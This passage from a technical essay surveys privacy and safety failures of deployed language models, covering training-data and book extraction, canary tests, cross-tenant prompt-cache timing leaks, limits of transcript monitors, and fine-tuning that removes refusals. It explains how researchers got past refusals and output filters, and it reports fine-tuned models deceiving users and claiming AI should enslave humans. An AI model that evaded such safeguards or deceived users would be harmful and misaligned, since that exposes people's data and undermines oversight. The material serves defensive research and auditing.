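The unusual prompt mentioned earlier asked the model to repeat itself endlessly. After doing so for a while, the model began producing other text, which was often nonsensical but sometimes copied directly from its training data. It emitted training data 150 times more often than in normal behaviour, making up about 3% of its output. For about $200, the researchers recovered more than 10,000 different passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. They also checked 15,000 outputs for personal information and found memorised details, such as email addresses and telephone numbers, in 16.9% of them.

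It is uncertain why long repetition made ChatGPT emit training data. In pre-training, developers join many documents together with a special marker between them, and the model learns to start afresh after each marker. Nasr and colleagues suspect that long repetition has a similar effect. They found signs of this in LLaMA's activations, but LLaMA did not emit training data, and they could not inspect ChatGPT's activations. The prompt also failed on every other production model they tried, so a result on one model is weak evidence about another.

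OpenAI had not published the training data, so the researchers built a reference dataset of nine terabytes from four public collections of text. They indexed it so that a program could quickly find any string. They counted a passage as memorised if at least 50 consecutive tokens matched the dataset exactly. They chose this threshold by comparing the collections with news articles written after the collections were made. Apart from direct quotations, no overlap exceeded 25 tokens, and they doubled that length to be safe.

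A match under this rule is strong evidence of memorisation, but the absence of a match is only weak evidence against it, because the training data may include pages missing from the nine-terabyte dataset. The researchers searched the web by hand for 494 outputs and found 150, while the dataset contained only 70.

A later version of the work, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), reports a second attack, which uses fine-tuning to undo the model's alignment. Together, the two attacks recovered thousands of training examples from proprietary models.

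### A billion hours without a report

OpenAI had said that 100 million people used ChatGPT each week. The researchers who found the flaw estimated from this that people had spent more than a billion hours with it, and as far as they knew, nobody had noticed how much training data it could emit. The estimate is rough, and OpenAI may have known more than it published. But even a tenth of that use would be far more than any test could reproduce.

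On 11 July 2023, while working on something else, one of the researchers noticed that ChatGPT behaved strangely when a prompt contained a repeated word. The team identified the strange text as training data only on 31 July, when they compared it with a public dataset and found long matches. In early August, several other people independently found the same behaviour and posted about it without realising that the model was reproducing training data. The trigger was therefore common enough for others to find, but they had no way to recognise the failure.

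The best existing tests would not have exposed this memorization either. Nasr and colleagues took the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted and gave ChatGPT the text leading up to the last 50 tokens of each. It completed only 3.5% exactly, although it had already produced all of them in response to the unusual prompt. A developer using the standard discoverable test would have concluded that the model had memorized almost nothing. The related instruction-following model, which is closer to a base model, completed 75% of the same passages, so the test itself was sound, but alignment had hidden ChatGPT's memorization.

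For this reason the researchers advise developers to test the base model, the aligned model and the whole system in production. They also point out that a bad result from the base model need not mean the aligned model is unsafe, since any base model can write hate speech, which alignment is meant to prevent. Memorisation calls for more caution, because alignment leaves the memorised passages in the weights and an unusual prompt may bring them out. Developers cannot tell from a high score on the base model which prompt will do so, but the score gives them a reason to keep looking. Outside testers often don't get this warning, because companies rarely let them use the base model.

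### Planting canaries

Unlike outsiders, a company that fine-tunes a model can add text to the training data before training begins. Carlini and colleagues developed a test that uses this ability.

1. Choose a format with a random part, such as "The random number is" followed by nine digits, and pick the digits at random. This is the canary.
2. Insert it into the training data. Use several canaries with different numbers of copies.
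3. Train a test model exactly as for the real product.
4. Compute the probability that the model gives to the canary and to the other strings of the same format. Rank them from most to least probable.
5. Convert the canary's rank into its exposure, where exposure = log₂(number of possible canaries) − log₂(rank of the planted one).

Nine digits allow a billion possible canaries, and log₂ of a billion is about 29.9. If the planted canary ranks first, log₂ of its rank is zero, so its exposure is about 29.9 bits. A rank of 1,000 lowers the exposure by about 10 bits, to 19.9. The table also shows how many guesses an attacker would need if they tried the strings in the model's order.

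| Rank of the planted canary | Exposure in bits | Guesses needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.9 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 19.9 | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 10.0 | 1 million |
| 500 million | 1.0 | 500 million |

Without the model, the attacker would need about 500 million guesses on average, so an exposure near 1 means the model doesn't help. Each additional bit of exposure halves the number of guesses.

In one experiment, Carlini and colleagues planted the number 281265017 in a model's training data and found that the model ranked it the most probable of the billion possibilities. It was about 15 times more probable than the runner-up, which differed from it in one digit. But the most likely digit after the words introducing the number was 0, not 2, so a user who accepted the model's likeliest suggestion at every step would never have seen the planted number. An attacker who used a suitable search method or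 knew the first few digits could recover it.

Scoring a billion strings is slow, so the researchers usually scored a sample and fitted a curve to estimate the rank. The estimated exposure can exceed the true maximum of 29.9 when the canary scores far better than the other strings. In their trials, they could always extract the number when the estimate was above 33 and never when it was below 31.

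The measure worked on real secrets as well as artificial canaries. Carlini and colleagues trained models on the emails of individual employees of Enron, the bankrupt energy company, and computed the exposure of ten social security and credit card numbers. They extracted three. They also tested Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails, which was trained on the messages of millions of users. Rare canaries showed no sign of memorisation. Even one inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only about 10, too low for them to extract it with any method they had. Google could use such results to decide how often a phrase must occur, and among how many users, before the model may learn it.

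The vendor of the support assistant could plant invented claim numbers in its tickets, some once and some ten times, and measure their exposure after training. If the numbers inserted ten times have high exposure, the policyholder's ticket, which staff had copied, is probably at risk too. The test requires access to the model's probabilities. Its result applies to the training method rather than to any particular ticket, so the vendor would still have to check the real tickets with the discoverable test.

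If exposure is high, the vendor can remove duplicates and delete personal details, though automatic deletion misses details that are mistyped or in unusual formats. Carlini and colleagues found that differentially private training prevented memorisation, whereas dropout and weight decay, two standard techniques against overfitting, did not. Differentially private training limits each example's influence on the weights and adds random noise. It reduced exposure from 31 to between about 1 and 3, but test error was at least 8% higher and training took 10 to 100 times as long with the software of the time.

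### Memorisation measured during training

Engineers who fine-tune a model usually watch its error on validation data, a set of examples kept out of training, and stop when the error no longer falls. Carlini and colleagues found that memorisation begins much earlier than that. In a small model, the exposure of a canary reached 3 after one pass over the data and 8 after three. When they trained on a smaller sample for longer, exposure peaked after ten passes, just as the test error reached its lowest point.

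Slack and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, fine-tuned language models with 1.4 billion to 70 billion weights, each on at most 5,000 examples for up to eight epochs (passes over the data). After every epoch, they gave the model 12, 16 or 20 tokens from a training example and checked whether its most likely continuation matched the next 20 tokens exactly. Memorisation rose sharply in the first few epochs, often well before the validation error or the task score was at its best, so an engineer tracking only those two measures would see improvement while memorisation increased.

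After ordinary fine-tuning, Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, had memorised 12.2% of the examples by this measure, and Llama 3 70B 25.7%. Some of these matches may be stock phrases, because 20 tokens is only about 15 words. The figures are not comparable with those for 50-token passages from pre-training. Medical text was among the categories with the highest rates, which should concern insurers.

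Slack and Al Moubayed also found that before a model could recite a passage exactly, it usually reproduced many of the passage's short phrases, though not always in the right order. They scored this warning sign by counting matching sequences of four, five and six tokens. Stopping training when the average score on the training examples passed 20 reduced average memorisation across six models from 18.4% with ordinary fine-tuning to 8.3%. Adding a penalty to the training objective for excessive confidence in such sequences brought it down to 5.5%, but the models then scored about 5% worse on their tasks than with ordinary training. The paper's headline reduction of up to 40% compares the penalty with early stopping. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the reduction is about 70%.

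All of these measurements require the training examples, which the company doing the fine-tuning has. None of them depends on customers using the assistant, so the vendor could have run them before connecting it to a website.

### Books from production models

ChatGPT's repetition flaw dates from 2023, and developers have since added further safeguards. For *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four systems in August and September 2025. They gave each one the opening words of a book and asked it to continue the text exactly. If the continuation at least roughly matched the book, they kept asking for more without supplying any more of the text. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied at once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers sent many randomly altered versions of the instruction until one worked.

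Ahmed and colleagues allowed small differences from the original text because long outputs contain small slips. Their program joined exact matches separated by a few differing words, then discarded any passage with fewer than 100 matching words. The table gives the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The cost covers only the requests to continue.

| System | Altered prompts needed | Share of book extracted | Cost |
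|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | $1.37 |

This choice was unusually successful. The researchers mostly picked books that an earlier study had found to be highly memorised by an open model, and even so, most of their runs on copyrighted books extracted 10% or less. They also caution against ranking the systems, because they used different settings for each and usually report the most successful run. As a control, they tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models had finished training. None of the systems could continue it even roughly, so the text extracted from the other books is unlikely to be good guesswork.

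The low figure for GPT-4.1 partly reflects its refusals. The model stopped at the end of the first chapter, but the researchers extracted more by restarting from the opening sentence of each chapter and retrying after refusals. It sometimes refused a request and later fulfilled an identical one, so a tester who gave up after one refusal would have underestimated how much it had memorised, as the standard test did with ChatGPT.

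Ahmed and colleagues informed the developers in September 2025 and waited 90 days, after which their procedure still worked on some of the systems. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested, so the percentages describe past models, but they show that two more years of work on safeguards had not removed the problem. Fine-tuning can also make a model reproduce memorised books that it normally withholds.

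### What filters and logs can catch

An output filter checks each response before the user sees it, and a log scan checks stored responses afterwards. Both need a copy of the protected text to compare with the output. A model's developer has its training data, but a company that builds on someone else's model usually has only its own fine-tuning data. That would let the company recognise the policyholder's ticket but not a passage from pre-training. An incomplete copy can miss most of the memorised text. With a random 200 gigabytes of their nine terabytes, Nasr and colleagues would have found slightly under 20% of it.

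OpenAI could have scanned ChatGPT's logs in this way. If ordinary conversations contained as much copied text as the researchers' first tests, a million tokens of output would have included about 200 copied tokens, or at most four passages of 50 tokens. Some would have been harmless, such as software licences or alphabetical lists of countries. The scan would have proved that the model memorised text, but OpenAI could not have inferred from a rate of 0.02% that another prompt could raise it to 3%.

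Filters that look for exact matches are easy to evade. According to the title of a paper by Ippolito and colleagues, which Ahmed and colleagues cite, preventing verbatim output "gives a false sense of privacy". In Ahmed and colleagues' own experiments, Gemini's safeguard against reciting copyrighted text sometimes returned an empty response, and Claude refused some requests to continue. Changing the settings, for example to shorten responses, got past these obstacles. Scanning whole sessions would work better than checking single responses, because the attack is obvious over a whole session. Extracting the Harry Potter book from Claude took 480 consecutive requests to continue. Someone has to decide to run such a scan, and it must tolerate small differences in wording.

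Personal details need a different filter because a phone number is too short for a 50-token or 100-word rule to catch. Nasr and colleagues searched for text that looked like a phone number, address or other personal detail, then looked it up in their dataset to see whether it was real. The support assistant could do the same with its tickets and block any customer's number, with an exception for the insurer's hotline. The vendor would then have to keep the sensitive tickets, or at least coded fingerprints of the numbers in them, for as long as the filter ran.

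None of these checks would detect a paraphrase. If the assistant described the policyholder's claim in different words, without her name or number, a neighbour could still identify her, but no string in the response would match the ticket. A comparison with training data would also miss details that another customer had typed into the live system that morning, because the model had never been trained on them.

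## Leaks between users of a shared model

Details that one customer types into a live system can reach another customer through the servers they share. Providers rarely run a separate copy of a large model for each customer, because the processors are expensive and would sit idle between requests. Each server processes several customers' prompts at once with a single copy of the weights. Using the model does not change its weights, so they carry no information between customers, but the servers also store temporary results to avoid repeating work, and these can.

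One such shortcut is prompt caching. Before a model writes the first token of its answer, it has to process the whole prompt. For each token, it computes numbers called keys and values, which it uses when processing later tokens. In the models behind chat services, these numbers depend only on that token and the tokens before it. If two prompts begin with the same 3,000 tokens, the server can store the keys and values for those tokens from the first prompt, reuse them for the second, and process only the rest. The first token then arrives sooner, but the cache does not change what the model would answer.

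If customers share a cache, a fast response shows the sender that somebody has recently sent a prompt with the same opening. An attacker who has obtained what may be a company's confidential system prompt can send it to the same service and time the response. Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *KeyPooling* that a cache hit distinguishes a prompt in real use from a forgery, though it does not identify the customer using it.

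### An audit of 17 providers

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested whether commercial providers shared caches between customers. An API is the interface through which other software sends prompts to a model. The researchers gave one account the role of victim and another the role of attacker, and proceeded as follows:

1. Generate a prompt of 5,000 random letters separated by spaces. No other customer will have sent anything like it.
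2. To try for a cache hit, send this prompt from the victim account. Then send a prompt from the attacker account that has the same first 95% and a different ending, and measure the time to the first token.
3. To produce a miss, send an entirely new random prompt and measure the same time.
4. Repeat both procedures in random order until there are 250 timings from each.
5. Compare the two sets of timings with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test.

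The tester needs many timings because network delays and server load also affect the response time. For any given time, say 0.4 seconds, the tester calculates the share of attempted hits that arrived within it and the share of misses that did. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between these two shares at any time, and Gu and colleagues counted only gaps in which the attempted hits were faster. Without caching, both procedures produce misses, so the two sets differ only by chance. With 250 timings in each set, chance produces a gap of about 27 percentage points or more only once in 100 million audits. The researchers chose this significance level, 10⁻⁸, and used a stricter one when they ran several tests on one service.

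The first test for caching used the same user in both roles. If it detected caching, later tests used two users in one organisation and then users in different organisations. A cache hit between organisations means that all customers share the cache.

Researchers tested 17 model providers in September and early October 2024 and detected caching at 8, of which 7 shared the cache across all customers. At OpenAI, this sharing affected a model that converts text into numbers for search. OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared caches only within an organisation. These results match both companies' documentation, which is evidence that the audit works. One test of a chat model cost at most $8.44. The researchers notified the providers in October 2024, and to their knowledge at least five made changes, such as ending the sharing between organisations.

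The audit can also miss a cache, so a negative result from timing is weaker evidence than a positive one. DeepSeek reported how many tokens of each prompt came from its cache. These counts confirmed that the researchers had produced cache hits, but the timings showed no significant difference. The counts also showed that DeepSeek kept users' caches separate.

Gu and colleagues could confirm a guess about someone's prompt but could not extract an unknown prompt token by token, because a single wrong token ends the match and many tokens are possible at each step. Repeating a measurement does not help much, because the attacker's first attempt puts the guess into the cache and later attempts may hit that copy. Ordinary use would not have exposed the shared cache, because every customer received a correct answer containing nobody else's text, and an operator would have seen response times improve.

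### Gateways that merge their customers

Many companies reach models through a gateway, a service that forwards requests to several providers. In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) tested the gateway OpenRouter in November and December 2025, using the timing test and, where a provider reported them, counts of cached tokens. The table shows whether one account could hit a cache entry another account had created.

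| Provider | Called directly | Through OpenRouter | Through OpenRouter with the customer's own provider key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groq | Not detected | 100% hit rate in token counts | Not detected |
| Fireworks | Not detected | Detected by timing (p = 4 × 10⁻¹⁵) | Not detected |
| OpenAI | Not detected | 4.8% hit rate in token counts | Not detected |

These providers keep a separate cache for each organisation, which they identify by its credentials. OpenRouter normally forwards its customers' requests under its own credentials, so a provider treats those customers as one organisation and they share a cache. The provider's isolation works as documented and OpenRouter forwards requests as intended. The fault appears only when the two systems are used together, so neither company would find it by testing its own part.

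Fahey tested only one model from each provider. His hit rate for OpenAI was also well below the 50% he required for a positive result from token counts. But two random prompts of this length would almost never share an opening by chance, so even a few hits are good evidence of sharing.

Sun and colleagues used a shorter test with built-in controls. Account A sends a new random prompt, account B sends the same prompt, A repeats it, and B sends an unrelated one. If the accounts share a cache, the service reports 0, h, h and 0 cached tokens, where h is the number of tokens reused. If they do not, it reports 0, 0, h and 0. A's repeat shows that the cache was working, and B's unrelated prompt shows that the service does not report a hit for every prompt.

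The researchers ran five open-source gateways with OpenAI and Anthropic. By default, none of the gateways gave each customer a separate provider credential, and with a shared credential all five let one customer hit another's cache entries. On OpenRouter, the researchers found that customers could hit each other's cache entries for 12 of 28 models, which carried about a third of the sampled traffic. On one commercial route, they also recovered eight consecutive positions of a text they had planted, which the 2024 audit could not do. Those positions held only 16 bits of information, enough to distinguish 65,536 possibilities, so this is still far from reading a stranger's prompt.

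The same fault can occur when a company runs a model on its own servers. According to *Governing the KV Cache* (2026), open-source serving software such as vLLM shares its cache across tenants, and tests on vLLM 0.26.0 confirmed the timing difference.

Giving each customer a separate cache removes the signal. *Mirage* (2026) notes that customers can then no longer reuse work on prompt openings they have in common. Gu and colleagues expected this loss to be small, since different users seldom send prompts with long identical openings. That assumption is less safe now that coding agents put long public instructions before every request. Sun and colleagues propose sharing the cache for those public instructions and keeping separate caches for everything after them. In their model of real agent traffic, this raised costs by only 1.7–2.5%.

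### Isolation as a comparison of two runs

Since a cached answer contains nothing wrong, a tester needs a definition of isolation that does not depend on the content of a single answer. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, supplied one. Tenant A does not interfere with tenant B if nothing A does affects what B sees. To make this exact, take any sequence w of commands from all users, and let w′ be the same sequence with A's commands deleted. Isolation requires that, for every possible w,

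output to B after w = output to B after w′.

The cache audits follow this pattern by comparing the attacker's timings with and without a matching prompt from the victim. The result depends on what the tester counts as output. Goguen and Meseguer assume that their model includes everything the system shows its users. A shared cache passes a test that compares only the text of the answers, but fails one that also compares response times.

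*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) explains why isolation between users differs from most security rules. Access control, for example, applies to each run of a system separately. One log entry can prove that a search index lacks permission checks, if it records the document and the reader's rights. With isolation, whether one run is acceptable depends on what happens in another. Clarkson and Schneider call rules of this kind hyperproperties. For some strict forms of isolation, two runs are enough to prove a breach if user B's inputs are the same in both, user A's differ, and B sees different results.

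Random sampling complicates the comparison, because two runs can differ even when no other tenant is present. The tester has to run each condition repeatedly and compare how often each answer appears. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) shows that the number of runs needed grows in proportion to 1/ε², where ε is the difference to detect.

Suppose the support assistant advises 50% of policyholders with a burst pipe to claim, but 60% when a certain note from the carrier is in the shared index. To have an 80% chance of detecting this change, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a tester needs about 400 runs with the note and 400 without it. Detecting a change of one percentage point would take about 40,000 runs with the note and 40,000 without it. If the note contained a canary, a single answer to a policyholder that included the canary would be enough to detect the leak.

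### What one transcript can reveal

Operators usually monitor conversations one at a time, with a person or program reading each transcript and deciding whether to flag it. Xu uses a classical statistical result to calculate the best score any such monitor could achieve.

The score is balanced accuracy, the average of two shares: the share of leaking transcripts that the monitor flags and the share of clean transcripts that it passes. A monitor that flags everything scores 50%, as does one that flags nothing or tosses a coin. Let A now stand for the set of transcripts that the monitor passes. Let P₀(A) be the probability that a clean transcript falls in this set, and P₁(A) the probability that a leaking one does. Then

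balanced accuracy = ½·[P₀(A) + 1 − P₁(A)] = ½ + ½·[P₀(A) − P₁(A)].

The total variation distance, TV, is the largest value that P₀(A) − P₁(A) can take for any set A. Therefore

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½·TV.

The total variation distance (TV) between clean and leaking transcripts is 0 if they have the same distribution, and 1 if no transcript can occur both with and without a leak. The best monitor reaches the limit by passing exactly the transcripts that are more probable without a leak. A monitor that makes random choices cannot exceed the limit, because its performance is an average over non-random monitors, none of which can exceed it.

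In Xu's example, a client asks which delivery address the carrier has on file, and the assistant gives another client's address. If any address is as likely to belong to one client as to the other, the transcript is equally probable with and without the leak, so TV is 0 and the limit is 50%, however capable the monitor. Now suppose that one leak in five produces an insurance policy number where the address should be, which never happens in a clean transcript. TV is then 0.2 and the limit is 60%. A monitor reaches this limit by flagging only policy numbers, which catches 20% of the leaks and passes every clean transcript.

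In Xu's experiments on tenant isolation, language models acting as monitors averaged 50.5% when given one transcript. Their average rose to 90.0% when they also received a second run, with the other tenant's data changed, and a rule for comparing the two.

A monitor can be useful even with a 60% limit, because the limit applies to a verdict on one transcript. Over 20 independent leaks, the monitor that catches one in five has about a 99% chance of flagging at least one, which is enough to start an investigation. If the TV is 0, judging more transcripts one by one does not help, and the monitor needs more information, such as the client's real address.

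### The ChatGPT leak of March 2023

Users discovered one well-known leak without comparing two runs. According to Paganini (2023), in *OpenAI*, several ChatGPT users reported on 20 March 2023 that other people's conversation histories were appearing in their accounts.

OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* traces the leak to a bug in redis-py, an open-source library. ChatGPT's server kept user information in a temporary store, and requests to that store shared a pool of connections. If the server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the reply, the reply stayed in the connection and an unrelated request could receive it. Usually this caused an error and the user had to try again, but if the leftover data happened to be of the expected type, the server accepted it as valid. At 1 a.m. that day, OpenAI made a server change that inadvertently caused a surge of cancelled requests,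 which made these failures much more frequent.

A fault in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of strangers' conversations. It may also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active during a nine-hour period, including names, email addresses and the last four digits of card numbers. This leak between users did not involve the language model, and people recognised it from a single screen.

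They could do so because they knew what they had discussed with ChatGPT, so an unfamiliar title in their own history stood out. A reviewer at OpenAI reading the same list would have seen only plausible titles. The bound still holds, but TV depends on what the observer knows, and for the account's owner it was close to 1. Similarly, the client who asked for the delivery address knows where they live and would notice a stranger's address at once. Clients would be less likely to recognise a wrong delivery date or another firm's compensation terms, and they would have no reason to suspect that a slightly faster response came from a leak.

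The number of failures probably also helped reveal the fault. OpenAI says the same fault may have exposed payment details before 20 March, but it confirmed no such cases. A tester with two accounts could have looked for the fault earlier by cancelling requests at random moments and checking whose data came back.

After the incident, OpenAI added a check that data from the store belongs to the user who requested it. A single run can therefore test part of the isolation between users, because the server can compare a record's owner with the person requesting it. The check cannot detect differences in response time. It also offers no protection once a model has included another user's details in its own text, because those details are no longer labelled with their owner.

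## Protections lost in fine-tuning

Unlike a shared cache or a misdirected reply, fine-tuning changes the model's weights, which can alter behaviour that the training data don't cover. Fine-tuning on tickets about parcels and insurance claims made the support assistant stop refusing some requests it would previously have refused.

On these tickets, the training program adjusts the weights to minimise

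loss = −Σ log p(reply | system prompt, customer's question),

where the sum runs over all the tickets and each reply is the one the staff member wrote. Refusals of harmful requests do not appear in this sum, so an adjustment that weakens them adds nothing to the loss. The vendor then checks the model on tickets kept out of training, which come from the same source and contain no harmful requests either. Customers rate the answers about parcels. Someone who asks how to enter a stranger's account and receives instructions has no reason to complain.

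### Refusals after harmless training

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) measured this effect on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. They wrote 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories of use that the two companies prohibit. GPT-4 scored every answer for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share of answers that scored 5. They kept the system prompt the same before and after training and minimized randomness in sampling, so that any difference would come from the fine-tuning.

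The training data were public and harmless. Alpaca and Dolly contain everyday instructions with answers, and LLaVA-Instruct contains questions about images. One pass over each dataset gave these harmfulness rates:

| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
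| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

Alpaca and Dolly cover many subjects, so even fine-tuning on a broad dataset can weaken refusals. The fine-tuned models remained capable at ordinary tasks. Their refusals weakened unevenly. Malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the worst of the 11 categories, so an average across all of them can hide a large loss in one. Adding 500 examples of refusals to the Alpaca data reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses from 31.8% to 19.7%, still well above the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning, and adding 1,000 did no better.

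An attacker can do far more damage than ordinary fine-tuning does, and with less data. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20, raised its rate of harmful responses from 1.8% to 88.8%. Ten examples with no harmful content, which taught the model to call itself an absolutely obedient agent, raised the rate from 0% to 87.3%. A company that screens training data only for harmful text would therefore accept the second dataset, even though it removes nearly all of the model's refusals.

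*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same weakness in newer models. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on only 100 Alpaca examples. The share of harmful requests that the models answered rose from 6.2% to 75.4% for Llama and from 7.3% to 63.6% for Qwen. The researchers also gave some copies extra safety training first, which lowered the share to 0%, but this offered little protection. After fine-tuning on the same 100 examples, the share was between 59.6% and 85.7%.

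General ability suffered less. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, Qwen fell from 74.3% to 69.7% and Llama from 68.6% to 55.0%. Anyone who ran a broad knowledge test would notice Llama's drop of nearly 14 points, but a vendor who looked only at answers about parcels could miss it.

These results do not show that newer models are more fragile than those of 2023, because Guo and colleagues made five passes over the data, with a higher learning rate and smaller batches than Qi and colleagues used in their main experiments. Qi and colleagues had found that such settings do more damage. The results also depend on the training method. With LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, Llama answered only 2.4% of the harmful requests after 100 examples, but 44.8% after 5,000. Qwen reached only 9.1% after 5,000. A vendor therefore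 can't infer its own model's rate from someone else's experiment, especially since Guo and colleagues tested no model larger than 8 billion weights.

### Why refusals are easier to lose than skills

Researchers disagree about why fine-tuning causes models to lose protections. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several proposed explanations. Alignment may mainly affect the first few tokens of an answer, or depend on a small fraction of the weights. Models may also tend to return towards their pre-training behaviour, because pre-training used much more data than later training.

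Guo and colleagues argue that the fine-tuned model still recognises a harmful request but no longer refuses it. After the 100-example training, ten safety examples brought the share of harmful requests it answered back to 0%. Ten examples could hardly teach a model from scratch which requests are harmful, so most of that knowledge must have survived the fine-tuning. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that models that process sound also continue to detect harm while their refusals weaken.

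Guo and colleagues also started the model's answers with "I'm sorry". This alone reduced the share of harmful answers from 85.7% to 34.9% in one version of Llama and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another. This result is weaker evidence, since a refusal naturally follows an apology. In another experiment, they copied the aligned model's internal state at the last layer into the fine-tuned model, which restored 96.9% of its preference for refusing. But that state determines the next token almost directly, so copying it was bound to restore most of the preference wherever the damage lay.

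If the opening words of a reply matter as much as some of this work suggests, support tickets are risky training data. Staff begin nearly every reply with some version of "Of course, I can help with that", and a model trained on the tickets learns to begin the same way.

The vendor could try to remove the tickets that conflict most with the model's safety training, but this would help only partly. Guo and colleagues used two published methods to select the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict. After training on those examples, Llama still answered more than half of the harmful requests.

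### Books that alignment had hidden

Alignment also stops a model from reciting memorised text, and fine-tuning can undo that as well. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, trained GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into prose, as a company might do for a writing assistant. They then measured how much of other books the models reproduced:

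1. Cut a book into excerpts of 300 to 500 words, and have GPT-4o summarise each in about half as many words.
2. Fine-tune the model to write the original excerpt when it receives the summary, the author's name and the required length.
3. Take a book that was not in the fine-tuning data, summarise its excerpts in the same way, and sample 100 answers to each summary.
4. Find every run of at least five consecutive words that an answer shares with the book. Delete any five-word stretch that also appears in the prompt, and keep what is left if it still has at least five words.
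5. Compute coverage, the share of the book's words that lie in at least one of these runs.

The test set contained 81 copyrighted books by 47 authors. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o's coverage averaged 7.36%, and it copied no run of more than 26 words. For 30 of the books, the researchers fine-tuned the models on other works by the same author, and coverage averaged 35%. For the other 51, none of them by Haruki Murakami, they fine-tuned only on Murakami's novels, and coverage averaged 49%. The second average is probably higher because that group includes best-sellers such as *Twilight*, and the models reproduced popular books more fully. Coverage reached 85–90% for some books, and the longest run in a single answer exceeded 460 words.

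Murakami's novels do not contain *Twilight*, so the models must have learned any long passages from it before fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues tried two other training sets to find out what kind of fine-tuning brings such passages out, and tested the models on Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*. Training on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are in the public domain, drew out about as much of the book as training on Murakami's. Training on machine-written stories produced much lower coverage and few long runs. The researchers conclude that training on real books, which the models had probably seen in pre-training, restores the models' access to other text from that stage.

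Llama 3.1 405B allowed a more direct check because Meta publishes both the base and aligned models. The base model reached 92.0% coverage and copied runs of up to 2,680 words. In the aligned model, coverage was between 10.5% and 24.5%, depending on the book. After fine-tuning on Murakami, coverage rose to between 49.7% and 80.3%. Alignment had hidden the text without removing it, as with ChatGPT's repetition flaw.

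### How much of the books came out

Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, accepts only part of this result. Cooper, who co-authored the earlier studies that extracted training data from ChatGPT and books from production models, agrees that fine-tuning can bring out text memorised in earlier training and that the runs of hundreds of words are genuine copies. But Cooper disputes the coverage, and so rejects the headline claim that the models reproduced 85–90% of a book.

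The usual threshold of 50 tokens is about 37 words. A run of five words, such as "two cups on the table", can match by chance, and the models had 100 attempts at each excerpt. Cooper counted 24 book-model pairs with coverage between 20% and 51% in which no answer shared more than 20 consecutive words with the excerpt it was meant to expand.

The summaries may also reveal the answer, because they contain the characters' names, the events in order and some of the book's own phrases. A capable model can rebuild a sentence from these pieces, and step 4 deletes only stretches of five consecutive words. According to Cooper, the published code even included an instruction for GPT-4o to use every sentence of the summary in the given order.

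Like Ahmed and colleagues, Cooper wants a control with books published after the models finished training. The machine-written stories are not such a control, because they change the fine-tuning data rather than the book under test. Training on them raised GPT-4o's coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale* from 6.3% to 19.4%, but its longest copied run stayed at 18 words. Coverage can therefore rise sharply without any sign that the model is reciting more of the book.

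As a different control, Liu and colleagues compared answers written for one book with the text of an unrelated one. Coverage averaged 11.1%. Chance matches therefore explain only a small part of the 49%, but this control does not account for words supplied by a summary of the right book. In their Murakami experiment, 76.6% of the covered words were in runs of five to nine words and only 5.6% in runs of 50 or more. By these figures, roughly 3% to 6% of an average book was in runs long enough to meet the usual standard. But GPT-4o's runs of more than 50 words covered 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*.

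Cooper is right that coverage greatly overstates how much of a typical book a user could obtain. The fragments are out of order, and Cooper estimates that GPT-4o's answers alone cost at least $11,500. The overstatement matters in a copyright case, where the question is whether the output could replace the book. But a tester can show that fine-tuning has weakened a protection with just a few long passages that the model produces only after fine-tuning, and Liu and colleagues found many.

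### Changes on unrelated subjects

Besides bringing back what alignment had suppressed, fine-tuning can change a model's conduct more broadly. Liu and colleagues compare their result with *Emergent Misalignment*, in which Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models to write code with security holes and not tell the user. The models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. They gave malicious advice, deceived users and asserted that AI should enslave humans. The researchers call this broader change emergent misalignment.

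The training data were narrow but, unlike Alpaca, not harmless. In a control experiment, the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The models still learned to write insecure code, but the effect did not appear. They seem to have learned something from the deception that they did not learn from the faulty code alone.

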